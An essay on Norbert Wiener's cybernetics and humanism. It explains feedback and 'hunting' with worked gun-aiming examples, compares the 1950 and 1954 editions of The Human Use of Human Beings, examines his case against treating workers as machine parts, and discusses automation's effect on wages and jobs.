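# Norbert Wiener's cybernetic humanism and the cybernetic management of labour

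## Norbert Wiener, feedback and the management of work

Norbert Wiener (1894–1964) was an American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals, machines and societies. Its central idea is feedback, which means controlling a system by measuring what it has done, comparing the result with what somebody intended, and correcting the difference. Wiener (1950) argued in *The Human Use of Human Beings* that using people as parts of a machine degrades them, and he hoped that automation would free them for work that needs learning and judgment. Employers have since used feedback to control workers. Warehouse software, for example, can count the items a worker handles each hour, compare the count with a target, and send a warning when the count falls short.

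### From gun control to cybernetics

Wiener's father, a professor of Slavic languages at Harvard, trained him from early childhood to be a prodigy. In *I Am a Mathematician*, Wiener (1956) recalled taking a bachelor's degree at fourteen and a Harvard doctorate at eighteen, then studying with Bertrand Russell and G. H. Hardy at Cambridge. He joined the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1919 and stayed for the rest of his career. Much of his early mathematics concerned probability and random motion, which later proved useful for a military problem.

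By 1940 planes flew at an appreciable fraction of the speed of a shell, so anti-aircraft gunners had to aim at where a plane would be when the shell arrived. In *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) explained why they could hope to predict that position. Pilots cannot dodge entirely at will, because too sharp a turn makes them black out or breaks up the plane, the controls take time to act, and a man under fire tends to fall back on his training. A pilot's past course therefore gives statistical evidence about his future one. Wiener worked out the theory of such predictions with the engineer Julian Bigelow, and the two designed apparatus to carry them out. The apparatus never saw combat; according to an essay in The New York Review of Books, the US Army chose a less sophisticated system from Bell Laboratories because it would be ready sooner.

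The project's way of describing people outlasted it. A human pilot flew the target and a human gun-pointer was usually part of the control system on the ground, so Wiener and Bigelow needed to fit both into the same mathematics as the machinery. They came to think that voluntary movement used feedback too. When someone picks up a pencil, the nervous system keeps registering how far the hand still has to go and reduces that distance, without the person choosing which muscles to contract. If this was right, the mechanism ought to fail in people as it fails in machines, by overcorrecting. So they asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether any patients overshoot when they reach for things and swing uncontrollably back and forth. He answered at once that some do, in a condition called purpose tremor, which is often associated with injury to the cerebellum.

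Wiener came to cybernetics by working out how to treat a gunner as a machine part. This was an awkward beginning for a humanist who would later protest against using people in that way.

Wiener's protest began with weapons. After the war, a research scientist working on controlled missiles at an aircraft company asked him for a copy of a paper he had written for the government. Wiener refused, and the *Atlantic Monthly* printed his letter in January 1947 under the title "A Scientist Rebels". He wrote that scholars customarily give information to anyone who seriously seeks it, but that the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had made clear that doing so was "not a necessarily innocent act". He argued that guided missiles could serve only to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately, and that a scientist who wanted no part in that had to take responsibility for whom he told. He conceded that the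 company could get the paper elsewhere, which made his refusal a protest for form's sake, but said he did not expect to publish any more work that might "do damage in the hands of irresponsible militarists".

*Cybernetics* followed in 1948. Wiener took the name from the Greek word for steersman. He was already worried about where the subject would lead. Some people hoped that a better understanding of society would outweigh the new field's contribution to the concentration of power, but Wiener called this "a very slight hope". Steve Heims, a physicist turned historian who wrote the introduction to the 1989 reissue of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, describes that book as a popularisation of *Cybernetics*, without the mathematics and with more about people and society.

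### How feedback works

Wiener's simplest example of feedback is an elevator door. Suppose the outer door on the fourth floor opens whenever someone has sent the elevator there. This usually works, but if the elevator is delayed, a passenger can step into an empty shaft. The remedy is to let the door open only when the elevator is there. Wiener defines feedback as control of a machine by its "actual performance rather than its expected performance".

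His second example adds a correction. A heavy gun swings easily when its grease is warm and sluggishly when the grease is frozen or full of sand, so the same order produces different movements on different days. Engineers therefore fit a device that reads how far the gun lags behind its ordered position and uses the lag to give it an extra push. In symbols:

correction = gain × (target − measured output)

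The target is the value the system is meant to reach. The gain is a number that determines how strongly the system reacts to a given shortfall.

If a gun points at 30 degrees and should point at 40, an order to move it ten degrees might shift it only five on a cold day, when the grease is stiff. Without feedback, it would stay there. With feedback, the device measures the remaining error of five degrees and moves the gun again, which leaves an error of two and a half, and it repeats this until the gun is very close to 40. The purpose of feedback here is to make the gun's final position depend much less on the stiffness of the grease.

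The trouble comes when the push is too strong. Suppose that the gun moves by exactly the correction at each step, and that the device then takes a new reading. The outcome depends on the gain:

| Gain | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 | 35 | 37.5 | 38.75 | creeps up to 40 |
| 1 | 30 | 40 | 40 | 40 | arrives at once |
| 1.5 | 30 | 45 | 37.5 | 41.25 | overshoots, then settles |
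| 2 | 30 | 50 | 30 | 50 | swings for ever |
| 2.5 | 30 | 55 | 17.5 | 73.75 | swings wider each time |

In the last row, the first error is 10 degrees, so the correction is 25 degrees and the gun ends up 15 degrees too far. The next correction is 37.5 degrees the other way, and each correction leaves a bigger error. Each step multiplies the error by (1 − gain), so the errors shrink only if the gain is between 0 and 2. Engineers call this swinging "hunting", and Wiener warned that it can end in the complete breakdown of the mechanism.

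No single gain is right for all conditions. A gain of 2.5 would suit a gun so stiff that it made only two-fifths of every movement ordered, because 2.5 times two-fifths is 1. On a warm day, the same gain would produce the result in the last row of the table.

Late information causes similar problems. A gain of 1 works perfectly with fresh readings, but if each correction uses the reading from one step earlier, the errors run 10, 0, −10, −10, 0, 10, 10 and so on indefinitely. This happens because the system is still reacting to a shortfall it has already corrected.

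In all these cases the method of correction stays the same. Wiener also described a higher grade of feedback, in which the record of past performance changes the method itself, and he was willing to call this learning. In his example, an ordinary automatic telephone exchange of the time handled a number that a subscriber rang three times a day no differently from one that he never rang. Wiener reported that the Dutch company Philips had improved its service by having the equipment record past calls and adjust its connections to them. Neither grade of feedback determines what the target should be. Somebody has to set it, and Wiener called the judgment involved "know-what", in contrast to the know-how that he thought Americans worshipped.

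### Islands of order

Wiener's larger reason for caring about feedback came from physics. The second law of thermodynamics holds that entropy, a measure of disorder, tends to increase in any closed system. Hot and cold water, for example, mix to lukewarm and do not separate again. A living thing is an open system, and can keep itself in order for a while by taking in food and information from outside. Wiener wrote of "local and temporary islands of decreasing entropy" in a universe that is running down, and he counted some machines among them. Feedback helps these islands last by continually correcting the drift towards disorder.

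A music box plays its tune whatever happens around it. An animal or a society that behaved this way would last only as long as its surroundings stayed the same. Wiener concluded that, because the future is uncertain, the human species is strong only insofar as it uses its capacity to learn. He therefore thought it a waste, as well as an indignity, to confine people to fixed functions like ants. Hayles (1999), in *Liberal Subjectivity Imperiled*, draws out the political implication that static or centralised control cannot cope with an unpredictable world.

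Physics supports Wiener's argument less than his prose suggests, because organisations differ from physical systems such as steel beams and steam. The second law does not forbid a rigid factory, and many have made money for decades. Wiener admitted in a footnote that some people doubted whether entropy and biological disorganisation were the same thing, and he put off answering them. Ordinary experience can support the claim that organisations need to learn, without thermodynamics.

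### The editions of 1950 and 1954

*The Human Use of Human Beings* exists in two versions, and later printings usually contain the milder one. In the 1950 version, Wiener set out to explain what machines might do in fields that had until then belonged to people, and to warn against a "purely selfish exploitation" of those possibilities. He attacked organisations in which all orders come from above and none return, an ideal he attributed to many "Fascists, Strong Men in Business, and Government". He called the book "a protest against this inhuman use of human beings".

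In the 1954 preface, Wiener instead devoted the book to Josiah Willard Gibbs's influence on science and on people's attitude to life. Gibbs was a physicist who had brought probability into the foundations of physics. Heims, who compared the editions, finds the second better organised, more philosophical and less political, but misses the bluntness of the first.

The largest political cuts were to the book's ending. In the closing pages of the 1950 edition, Wiener accused American businessmen and soldiers of copying Soviet methods, compared the FBI in its role as political censor with the Soviet secret police, and denounced loyalty oaths for teachers. He also wrote that what deserved respect in Communism was its loyalties and its insistence on "the dignity and the rights of the worker". Little of this criticism of America remains in the 1954 edition. Wiener also cut much non-political material,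 including passages on dwindling natural resources, a possible energy crisis and the dangers of synthetic food, and added newer science, such as the British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby's work on machines that learn.

People disagree about why Wiener revised the book. Wiener said he wanted to bring it up to date and remove defects. Heims points to the anti-Communist mood of 1954, which would have made a publisher prefer another emphasis, and to Wiener's lecture tour of India and other projects, which kept him busy. Mark Stahlman, who describes Wiener as his godfather, called the editions "practically different books" in *cybernetics and the Internet*, a mailing list post he wrote as Newmedia (2006). He concluded that Wiener had decided it was too late to warn anyone. Heims is more reliable on the text, since he identifies particular changes and says that several chapters are essentially the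 same. Both are guessing about the motive, but Heims's guess assumes less.

Wiener kept his protest about work in the 1954 edition. He still makes the comparison with ants, and he still criticises the businessman who hides from his employees behind "a shield of yes-men" and the laboratory head who begrudges his subordinates the chance to think for themselves.

### Three ways of managing work

Managers were interested in Wiener early on. *Time*'s science pages reported that he was guest of honour at a Manhattan dinner of the Society for the Advancement of Management, and remarked that hard-headed businessmen now listened to him. The society had grown partly out of an earlier one named after Frederick Taylor, the American engineer whose ideas about factory work were by then half a century old.

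Under Taylor's **scientific management**, or Taylorism, managers time each task, decide the best way to do it, and require workers to follow it. The method includes a target and a measurement, but in Taylor's day the information travelled slowly, through stopwatch readings, foremen and pay packets.

**Algorithmic management** is the use of software to assign, direct or evaluate work, or to discipline workers, as human managers once did. For example, a program may offer a delivery to the nearest courier. Because the definition depends on who or what does the managing, it includes some software that uses no feedback, such as a program that prints a fixed rota and never checks whether workers turned up.

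**Cybernetic labour management** means managing work through a continuous loop that measures workers, compares them with a target and corrects them. Analysts use the label, but employers seldom do. It partly overlaps with the other two. A supervisor with a tally board could run such a loop by hand, but software makes it far faster and cheaper.

Wiener's formula fits the loop. If the target is 100 parcels an hour and a worker handles 90, the shortfall is 10. The correction may be a message on a screen, a talk with a supervisor or the loss of a shift, and the gain corresponds to how harshly the employer reacts to a given shortfall. But a worker, unlike a gun, may speed up, cut corners, get hurt or object that the target was foolish, and the formula has no term for that objection.

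Wiener's science did not rule out using cybernetics to manage labour. He held that giving an order to a person is not essentially different from giving one to a machine, because in both cases a command goes out and a signal of compliance comes back. His ethics set people apart from machines. Heims warned that without Wiener's social philosophy, the rest of cybernetics could serve a "highly mechanical and dehumanizing" outlook.

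Wiener used the phrase "the human use of human beings" to mean employing people in ways that draw on their capacity to learn, judge and take responsibility. He wanted machines to regulate themselves through feedback so that people could leave routine work to them. Cybernetic labour management instead places workers inside the feedback loop, measuring and correcting them against a target that someone else chooses.

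## Wiener's case against using people as parts of a machine

Wiener's argument against using people as machine parts begins with the anatomy of ants. He thought that many Americans who put efficiency first would like everyone to be bound to a single function from childhood, as a serf was bound to his land. Few of them would have said so in public, but he believed that the way they ran their companies and laboratories revealed this preference. An ant colony is organised this way, with workers remaining workers and soldiers remaining soldiers. Wiener called a human society of the same kind fascist, and he set out to show that the people who wanted one misunderstood both ants and human beings.

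### Ants and people

Wiener started from the idea that the structure of a machine or an organism indicates what performance to expect from it. An ant's external skeleton cannot grow, so the ant has to shed it at intervals. Between larva and adult, metamorphosis also tears down and rebuilds much of the ant's body, including the nervous system. Memory seems to require some continuity of structure, so Wiener inferred that an adult ant keeps little of whatever the larva learned. The adult must behave correctly almost from the start, so its behaviour has to come from its construction.

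In Wiener's account, breathing also limits insects. Air reaches their tissues by diffusing through fine tubes, and the time this takes grows with the square of the distance. This keeps insects small, and because their nerve cells are not much smaller than human ones, they have room for far fewer. Wiener compared the resulting animal to a computer that has all its instructions on tape from the beginning and almost no feedback.

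Human beings have a skeleton that grows with them and a very long childhood. A mouse starts breeding after a twelfth of its life, whereas people reach puberty after about a fifth of theirs. Wiener estimated that learning could take up forty per cent of a human life, and he concluded that learning is as natural a basis for human society as inherited behaviour is for an ant colony.

Wiener underestimated how much ants can learn. Foragers of some desert species, for example, learn their way home by landmarks. But his argument depends only on a large difference between what people can learn and what a fixed job requires of them, and findings about ants do not remove that difference.

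In steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. The structure of an organism indicates what performance to expect from it.
2. An ant's structure fixes most of its behaviour and leaves it little room to learn.
3. Human structure equips people to learn for much of their lives and to adapt to radical changes around them.
4. People confined to one function, repeated over and over, use little of this capacity.
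5. Confining people in this way degrades them.
6. It also wastes abilities that would have been valuable to society.
7. The future is uncertain, and human beings cope with it by learning.
8. A society that confines people to fixed functions therefore adapts badly and reduces its chances of lasting.

Wiener concluded that nobody should organise a human society like an ant colony. Most of the steps in his argument are factual claims that biology or history could in principle confirm or refute, but the claim that confinement degrades people is a moral judgment, which anatomy could not confirm.

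The claim about unused capacity is weaker for jobs that take up less of a person's life or are easier to leave. An ant is a worker all its life, but a person who packs boxes until five can study law in the evening or leave the job. Wiener's own target was "permanent individual functions", which would not include a summer job. A ten-hour shift that leaves someone too tired to read brings that person closer to the ant's condition than a four-hour shift doing the same work. Wiener seems to have had this in mind when he hoped that the end of repetitive factory work would give people the leisure they need for their "full cultural development".

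### Waste and degradation

Wiener made two separate complaints in a single sentence: that using people as parts of a machine degrades them, and that it wastes them. The complaint about waste is more likely to persuade a manager. Wiener wrote that a person condemned to repeat the same functions "will not even be a good ant", and that people who organise others in this way make the human race run at "much less than half-steam".

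But this argument protects workers only while somebody gains more from their learning than from their obedience. Suppose ten engineers study a company's records and keep redesigning the work of a thousand packers, who follow instructions. The company learns and adapts without the packers doing so. Wiener's own account of machines that learn weakens the packers' protection further, because equipment that revises its methods from past records might eventually do the engineers' work too.

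Society may still lose by leaving the packers' abilities unused. But the loss would be spread over many people and many years, so the company would have little reason to prevent it. Wiener observed the same problem in lumber and mining, where industrialists had taken all the profit they could and let the public "pick up the pieces".

In a passage of *Cybernetics* that Radical Notes reprinted in *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, Wiener also feared that machines would leave people of ordinary ability with nothing to sell that anyone would pay for. His answer was a society based on "human values other than buying or selling". *The socialism of Norbert Wiener*, Greg Adamson's essay on Wiener's politics, takes these words as its motto. Wiener's case against treating people as cogs can't rest only on their usefulness, because he plainly would have objected even after their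 learning had lost its market value.

Wiener stated the complaint about degradation more harshly in the 1950 edition, where he compared a factory hand with a galley slave. He wrote that chaining a man to an oar and using him as a source of power degrades him, and that giving him a purely repetitive factory task, which uses only a minute fraction of his brain, degrades him almost as much. The comparison is missing from the opening chapter of the much better-known 1954 edition.

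Wiener's comparison of the factory hand to the galley slave is powerful but not very careful. A factory hand draws wages and can resign. If the two conditions are almost equally degrading, most of the wrong done to the galley slave lies in how little of his ability the work uses, and only a small part in his being chained. That seems backwards, because a slave who navigated the ship would have a more interesting job but would still be a slave. Wiener did better in his chapter on law, where he treated coercion as a separate wrong.

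The argument from dignity, unlike the argument from usefulness, does not depend on any promised benefit. Wiener expected life on earth to end eventually, and he compared human beings to shipwrecked passengers on a doomed planet. He thought that decency need not vanish in a shipwreck, and he hoped that people would go down in a manner "worthy of our dignity". Doomed passengers have no further use for one another's talents, so he cannot have valued dignity merely as an aid to survival. He still needed a reason to think that leaving a capacity unused injures the person who has it.

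### "An element in the machine"

Wiener's best-known statement of the case comes near the end of the book, after a warning against handing decisions to machines. He explains that he does not mean only machines made of metal. When an organisation uses people "as cogs and levers and rods", he argues, it matters little that they are flesh and blood. Whatever is used as an element in a machine "is in fact an element in ...". Adamson cites the passage to page 185 of the 1954 edition.

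Wiener counted government bureaus, large laboratories, armies and corporations among the machines of flesh and blood. He could mean the phrase almost literally, since in cybernetics it makes little difference what a system is made of. A clerk who stamps every form that meets three conditions does the same job as an electrical switch that closes when three currents arrive. An organisation made up of such clerks also has the failings of a machine, because nobody in it asks whether the three conditions are the right ones.

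Wiener's wording suggests that the clerk can be degraded even if he or she really is an element in a machine. He complained that such organisations do not use people "in their full right as responsible human beings". The clerk could still object to a rule or answer for its consequences, but the job makes no use of this. The difference between a clerk and a switch therefore matters a great deal for judging whether the organisation treats anyone badly, even though it hardly matters for predicting what the organisation will do.

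This emphasis on responsibility fixes a weakness in the comparison with ants. Wiener thought that a machine with the same structure as a human body would in theory have the same intellectual capacities, and he credited even the telephone exchange with learning. If the ability to learn were enough for dignity, the exchange would have some dignity too.

In *Robot Makes Free* (*Radical Philosophy*, 2023), Daniel Nemenyi suggests a better dividing line. He traces Wiener's usual term, "automatic machine", back to Aristotle, who held that the capacity to make decisions sets human beings above other animals. An automatic machine in this sense moves but cannot choose its own ends. In a talk before a student production of *R.U.R.*, Karel Čapek's Czech play about artificial workers, in May 1950, Wiener imagined an aeroplane factory staffed by two dozen robots and one human being, a "taping expert"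 who told the machines what to do. On Nemenyi's reading, the robots would still be the programmer's puppets even if they built whole fleets of aeroplanes.

Nemenyi also describes the cover of the 1950 edition, which shows two human figures merged inside a gear wheel and powering it. He contrasts them with Charlie Chaplin's Tramp in *Modern Times*, who gets trapped between the gears but never becomes part of the machinery.

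Which jobs pass depends on the standard chosen. An engineer who designs missiles may learn something every day and still have no say in what the missiles are for. The job meets a standard based on learning but fails one based on responsibility, and Wiener refused to help with such work. But few employees choose all the purposes of their jobs. Immanuel Kant's rule against treating people *merely* as means allows ordinary employment, and Wiener's title likewise implies that some ways of using people are acceptable. A reasonable standard would be whether workers can question a purpose and refuse to serve it, and Wiener's demand for two-way communication lends some support to this standard.

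### Justice and duress

Wiener took his principles of justice from the French Revolution and set them out in a short chapter on law. He defined liberty as each person's freedom to develop "the full measure of the human possibilities embodied in him". Equality meant that what is just for A and B remains just when they change places. *Fraternité* meant a good will between people that has no limits "short of those of humanity itself". He added that these principles forbid anyone to use the strength of his position to "enforce a sharp bargain by duress", and that the state should not infringe freedom more than necessary.

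The rule about duress comes from Wiener's account of contracts. When one person agrees to perform a service and another agrees to pay for it, he thought the law could safely let them judge whether the bargain was fair, provided that both knew exactly what they had agreed to and neither put pressure on the other from outside the contract. Either could refuse a bargain they found unfair. But some laws are unjust, he wrote, because they assume a freedom of choice that one party does not have in existing social circumstances. He gave peonage, which means forcing people to work off their debts, as an example of such an abuse.

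His fullest example is the land treaties between white settlers and Native Americans. The Native Americans were under duress, because they had neither the numbers nor the weapons to bargain on equal terms. The two sides also understood the treaties differently. The Native Americans did not think of land as private property and meant to grant hunting rights, while the settlers, on the kindest interpretation, believed they were buying the land outright. Wiener concluded that the treaties lacked even a semblance of justice.

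An employment contract can have both faults. If a worker will lose her home unless she accepts the employer's terms, she is hardly as free to refuse them as Wiener's account of contracts requires. If the contract obliges her to meet "the current rate", which the employer can change every week, she cannot know what she has agreed to. Wiener held that people must be able to work out their rights and duties in advance. He put this requirement before fairness, and thought that a rule nobody can predict cannot be fair, however good its author's intentions.

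Wiener does not say how much pressure amounts to duress. Nearly everyone works because they need money, so if need alone counted, almost all employment would be forced. Even the poorest factory hand would be entirely free if only violence or threats counted. His phrase about the strength of someone's position suggests comparing the two sides. A worker who urgently needs a job is under less duress when the employer urgently needs workers than when the town has only one factory. His test of equality also helps, since a manager can ask whether she would accept the terms if she and the worker changed places.

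Wiener based this case on ideas of justice, which he observed have varied as much as the world's religions. He doubted that anyone could justify them by "any higher sanction than our moral code itself". He wrote from a liberal outlook with mainly Western roots, and claimed only to state what he and the people around him considered necessary for justice.

### Bynum's reading and the is-ought objection

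The philosopher Terrell Ward Bynum regards Wiener as the founder of computer ethics and has tried to give his principles a firmer basis. Bynum presents him as a theorist of human flourishing who, like Aristotle, thought that people can reach their full potential only by taking an active part in a community. Living well means realising one's potential through learning, reasoning and creative adaptation. Liberty comes first among the principles because people need freedom to do this. Equality follows because the purpose of life is the same for everyone, and good will is included because freedom is best served when people look out for one another. Bynum counts the limit on state compulsion as a fourth principle.

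This philosophy is tidier than the one in Wiener's book, partly because Bynum's list includes the sentence about restraining the state but omits the one just before it, about people who enforce bargains by duress. The omission matters much more in a discussion of work than it would in a theory of government, because an employer's power is private, and the omitted sentence is the only one that deals directly with private power.

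Bynum also writes that Wiener "derived" the principles of justice from the purpose of a human life, and that Wiener's view of human nature leads readily to an account of this purpose. Wiener's chapter on law contains no such derivation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer and Information Ethics*, which sets out the same interpretation, attributes to Wiener the conclusion that the purpose of human life is to flourish as the kind of information-processing organism that people naturally are. But in the passage it quotes in support, Wiener says only that people, unlike ants, are physically equipped for "vast learning and study", which does not show that learning and study are their purpose.

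The is-ought objection applies to this step. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morality move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining how the second could follow from the first. People's bodies equip them to learn, but also to deceive and strangle one another, and nobody thinks they ought to develop those last two abilities to the full. Encouraging learning and discouraging strangling requires a moral reason that anatomy does not provide.

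Wiener's best reply would be to give up any claim to derive his moral conclusion from biology. Liberty, as he defined it, is the freedom to develop one's possibilities, not a duty to do so. A gifted violinist may stop playing whenever she likes, but others may not arrange her life so that she cannot play. The biology shows how much people lose when somebody confines them, and by the principle of liberty it is wrong to impose that loss on them. I-beams and relays have no such loss to suffer. The argument is then valid, but anyone who rejects the principle can reject the conclusion, as Wiener more or less admitted.

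For the same reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy goes too far in crediting Wiener with the materials for "a refutation of ethical relativism". It argues that very different cultures could all let people flourish, so cultural variety does not rule out shared principles. That is a fair answer to someone who argues from variety alone, but it does not refute a relativist who rejects Wiener's view of human nature or of a good society, because the argument assumes both.

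Heims's picture of Wiener fits this admission better. He places Wiener's personal philosophy closer to existentialism than to the logical analysis prominent in his day, and quotes Wiener's description of our main obligation as establishing "arbitrary enclaves of order and system" in a chaotic moral universe. "Arbitrary" would be an odd word for a purpose that nature had fixed. Wiener also wrote of "framing our values" so that the brief accident of human existence could count as all-important. This sounds like someone who thought that people commit themselves to human dignity rather than discover it in their anatomy. Bynum's version may be the better starting point for a theory of ethics, but Heims's is more convincing as history.

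### People who prefer routine

Some people like routine work because they can think about other things while doing it, leave it behind when they go home, and avoid decisions they would rather not make. Wiener called repetitive tasks "deadly uninteresting", but he based his argument on anatomy rather than anything factory workers had told him.

Wiener's principle of liberty can accommodate people who prefer routine work. If someone has real alternatives, chooses routine and can later change her mind, nobody has confined her. Her situation is different if routine work is all her town offers, or if her shifts are too long for her to prepare for anything else.

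Wiener could also reply that using people as parts of a machine can be wrong even if they are content. In the human ant-state he described, the rulers would ideally condition everyone from birth for a particular occupation. If the conditioning worked, people might be entirely satisfied. A critic who considered only satisfaction would then have no complaint, but Wiener could still object that these people had never had the chance to want anything else.

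This reply is easy to abuse, since it lets an observer dismiss any preference he does not share. A practical check would be to offer varied work at the same pay and hours, with training, and see who takes it. If some people still chose the routine job, it would be presumptuous to tell them that it degraded them. Wiener's 1950 claim that repetitive factory work is in itself almost as degrading as the galleys is therefore too strong, though he has a much better case against employers who leave people no choice.

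### Whose learning counts

Some of Wiener's evidence reflects his life in universities. He got his figure of forty per cent by noting that education for "the higher walks of life" continues until about thirty, in a life of seventy-five years. For a machinist who left school at sixteen, the same calculation gives about 21 per cent. Wiener attributed the long period of learning to the physical structure of human beings, but a machinist and a surgeon share that structure and differ in what their society offered them and what they chose.

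Wiener's argument also reflects his personal taste. He worried that the leisure created by automation might produce results as "trivial and wasteful" as most of what radio and the movies had achieved so far. Someone who wants to spend a free evening at the movies could reasonably object that this is not his concern.

The charge of snobbery weakens the figure more than the principle. Wiener's idea of learning covered much more than schooling. He explained manual skill by the messages that joints, muscles and tendons send to the nervous system, so a machinist who adjusts a cut by feel is using the same capacities that distinguish a person from an ant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists nurses, midwives, artisans and tradesmen beside scientists and diplomats among the people who can flourish in his sense. The list is not Wiener's, but his principles exclude none of these people. Adamson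 adds that Ken Coates, a British campaigner for workers' control of industry, wrote favourably of Wiener's concern about the waste of human capacity, so the idea made sense to people in the labour movement too.

A related but more serious problem is that if dignity depended on the capacity to learn, people with severe intellectual disabilities would have less of it, and an employer could treat them more like machine parts. Wiener's principle of good will rules this out because it extends to all of humanity, but his comparison of people with ants adds nothing to that protection.

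### What the work is like for the worker

Heims admired Wiener but thought that Wiener neglected subjective experience. According to Heims, cybernetics tends to belittle a person's sensations, feelings and sense of being alive, and to treat them only as information that helps an organism survive. He also criticised Wiener's heavy use of engineering metaphors for human and social life.

The neglect affects the argument about work. Wiener's comparison with ants measures what a job leaves unused, so it can show wasted talent but not pain, fear or humiliation. Two jobs can be equally repetitive, but in one people talk as they work and rest when they are tired, while in the other a supervisor shouts at anyone who slows down. Both leave the same capacities idle, yet almost everyone would regard the second as worse.

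Leaving feelings out has some merit. An inspector can find out whether a job involves any judgment without seeing into anyone's mind, and an employer cannot excuse a degrading job by pointing to cheerful workers. Wiener's idea of good will between people also gives a reason to care about a colleague's misery. But he did not make this part of his account of what makes a use of people inhuman, so Heims's criticism stands.

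In *Work and Its Discontents* (1956), the American sociologist Daniel Bell starts from the worker's life rather than from unused talent. He asked why factories had remained so large when newer designs no longer required it. Part of his answer was that engineers can think of efficiency in purely technological terms because they leave out the large amount of time workers spend travelling. If two thousand people each travel 45 minutes to a factory and 45 minutes home, they spend three thousand hours a day travelling, none of which the factory pays for. Bell wondered whether it might be cheaper to move materials and parts twice a week than to move the workers twice a day.

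Wiener took the underlying idea from Percival and Paul Goodman, brothers who had written a book on planning communities. They pointed out that a piece of metal does not use up its "time of life" while it waits for a truck, and does not mind being compressed. Waiting does use up part of a worker's life, and she may well mind how she is treated.

This gives a reason for not treating people as machine parts that does not depend on how much they can learn. It applies to people with little aptitude for study as much as to prodigies, and to interesting jobs as well as dull ones. It would not fully replace Wiener's concern, because a short and comfortable job can still leave someone with no say in anything that matters. But it covers harms that his comparison with ants misses. For example, a job could teach workers something new every week, and so meet Wiener's standard for learning, while making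 them queue unpaid at the gate for an hour a day.

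## Machines that replace judgment and the letter to the auto workers' union

Wiener expected machines to take over most of the repetitive jobs he thought degrading, and he called this the second industrial revolution. The first had replaced muscle, beginning with steam engines that pumped water out of mines, a job that slaves had done in the silver mines of New Spain. By 1950 a man with only a pick and shovel could do little more than tidy up after a bulldozer. Wiener thought the second revolution would replace routine judgment, such as that of a mechanic who watches the cutter on an ordinary lathe and adjusts it by hand.

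### The automatic factory

Wiener took the car assembly line as his main example, because it employed more labour than any other part of a car factory. His automatic version starts with sensors, which he called sense organs. Instrument companies already made most of them for workers to read, such as photoelectric cells, thermometers, acidity meters and gauges for the thickness of paper. They only needed a device to turn each reading into digits for a computer.

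The computer uses these digits to work out what should happen next. It handles only weak electrical signals, but vacuum tubes can amplify its output enough to control a steel-rolling mill. Engineers called writing a program "taping" because programs came on tape. The tape can fix every step in advance, or the machine can revise it based on its own results, which Wiener regarded as a kind of learning.

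Effectors then carry out the computer's instructions. Some, such as motors that turn valves, were already common, but Wiener admitted that engineers would have to invent others to do the work of a human hand guided by an eye. He suggested leaving smooth metal lugs on a car frame as reference points. A photoelectric device would follow spots of paint to bring a drill close to a lug, and the drill would press against the lug firmly enough to fix its position without doing damage.

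Finally, the sensors measure the work after each process as well as before it. If the holes start drifting slightly too far left, the computer can move the next one to the right. Wiener thought this feedback made the factory as a whole resemble a complete animal, whereas a computer alone was more like an isolated brain.

The idea of a factory program came partly from scientific management. Wiener wrote that the time studies of Taylor and the Gilbreths, who also studied how workers moved, had made programming familiar in factories, and that it was ready to transfer to the machine. Once an engineer has written a job as a fixed sequence of steps, it matters much less whether a person or a motor carries them out.

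Wiener did not think cost would be much of an obstacle. The largest computers cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, but much of that went to design, because almost every machine was a new model. He guessed that a standard machine good enough to control a factory would cost a few thousand. Taping required an expert, but a factory would need it only once for each new setup.

Wiener expected offices to change too, because data from the assembly line could go straight into the accounts. The machine, he wrote, "plays no favorites between manual labor and white-collar labor". He thought corner groceries and garages would escape automation because they were too small to pay for the equipment or their work was too varied to program on tape. He also thought farm labourers would be partly safe because crops and weather vary so much.

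Others had already published similar plans. In 1946, *Fortune* printed *Machines Without Men*, in which the Canadians J. J. Brown and E. W. Leaver proposed a factory of sensors, computers and mechanical arms, with only managers and technicians left to run it. The historian David F. Noble describes the article in *Forces of Production*. Brown and Leaver recommended their devices partly because the machines never got tired and would "never demand higher wages". They also expected waves of temporary unemployment and proposed to respond with training, higher pay and a working week of two or three days.

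### Competing with slave labour

Wiener was much less confident that society would cope. He called the automatic machine "the precise economic equivalent of slave labor", because its owner buys and maintains it but pays it no wages. He argued that anyone who competes with slave labour must accept its economic conditions.

The argument does not depend on whether machines have feelings. If an employer can get the same output from a machine or from people, and chooses whichever is cheaper, the people cannot earn more for that output than the machine costs. When one machine does the work of several workers, they have to share its cost between them:

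highest hourly wage = machine's cost per hour ÷ number of workers it replaces

Suppose that a machine costs $20,000, lasts five years and does the work of three people, and that power and repairs come to 50 cents an hour. The more hours a year it runs, the more thinly the owner can spread the purchase price:

| Hours of use a year | Purchase cost per hour | Total cost per hour | Highest wage |
|---|---|---|---|
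| 4,000 | $1.00 | $1.50 | $0.50 |
| 2,000 | $2.00 | $2.50 | $0.83 |
| 400 | $10.00 | $10.50 | $3.50 |

The federal minimum wage in 1950 was 75 cents. In the first row, no employer could legally pay the three workers little enough to match the machine, so they would lose their jobs. The last row might describe a corner garage. The ceiling there is far above what most American workers earned at the time, so the mechanic's job is safe, as Wiener expected.

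The comparison with slavery is too mild in one respect. The cost of a machine can stay below what it takes to keep a person alive, while the cost of slave labour cannot, because a slave-owner has to feed his slaves.

But the ceiling applies only to tasks that the machine can do. Automatic equipment breaks down, and somebody has to repair it. *The CIO Faces Automation*, an article in *Dissent*, reported that highly automated plants needed far less labour overall but that maintenance workers made up a much larger share of it. This helps people with the right skills, though a larger share need not mean many more jobs. If a plant cuts its workforce from 100 to 40 while its maintenance staff grows from 10 to 12, the maintenance share rises from 10 to 30 per cent, but the plant has added only two maintenance jobs.

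Automation also makes goods cheaper, which leaves buyers with more to spend. The essay *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* criticises Wiener for ignoring this and quotes an example. Suppose a hot dog takes two units of labour and a bun takes one, so 30 units make ten of each. If a machine halves the labour needed for a hot dog, the same 30 units can make fifteen of each. Hot dogs now use 15 units of labour instead of 20, and buns use 15 instead of 10. Some people have to change jobs, but there is as much work as before and more food.

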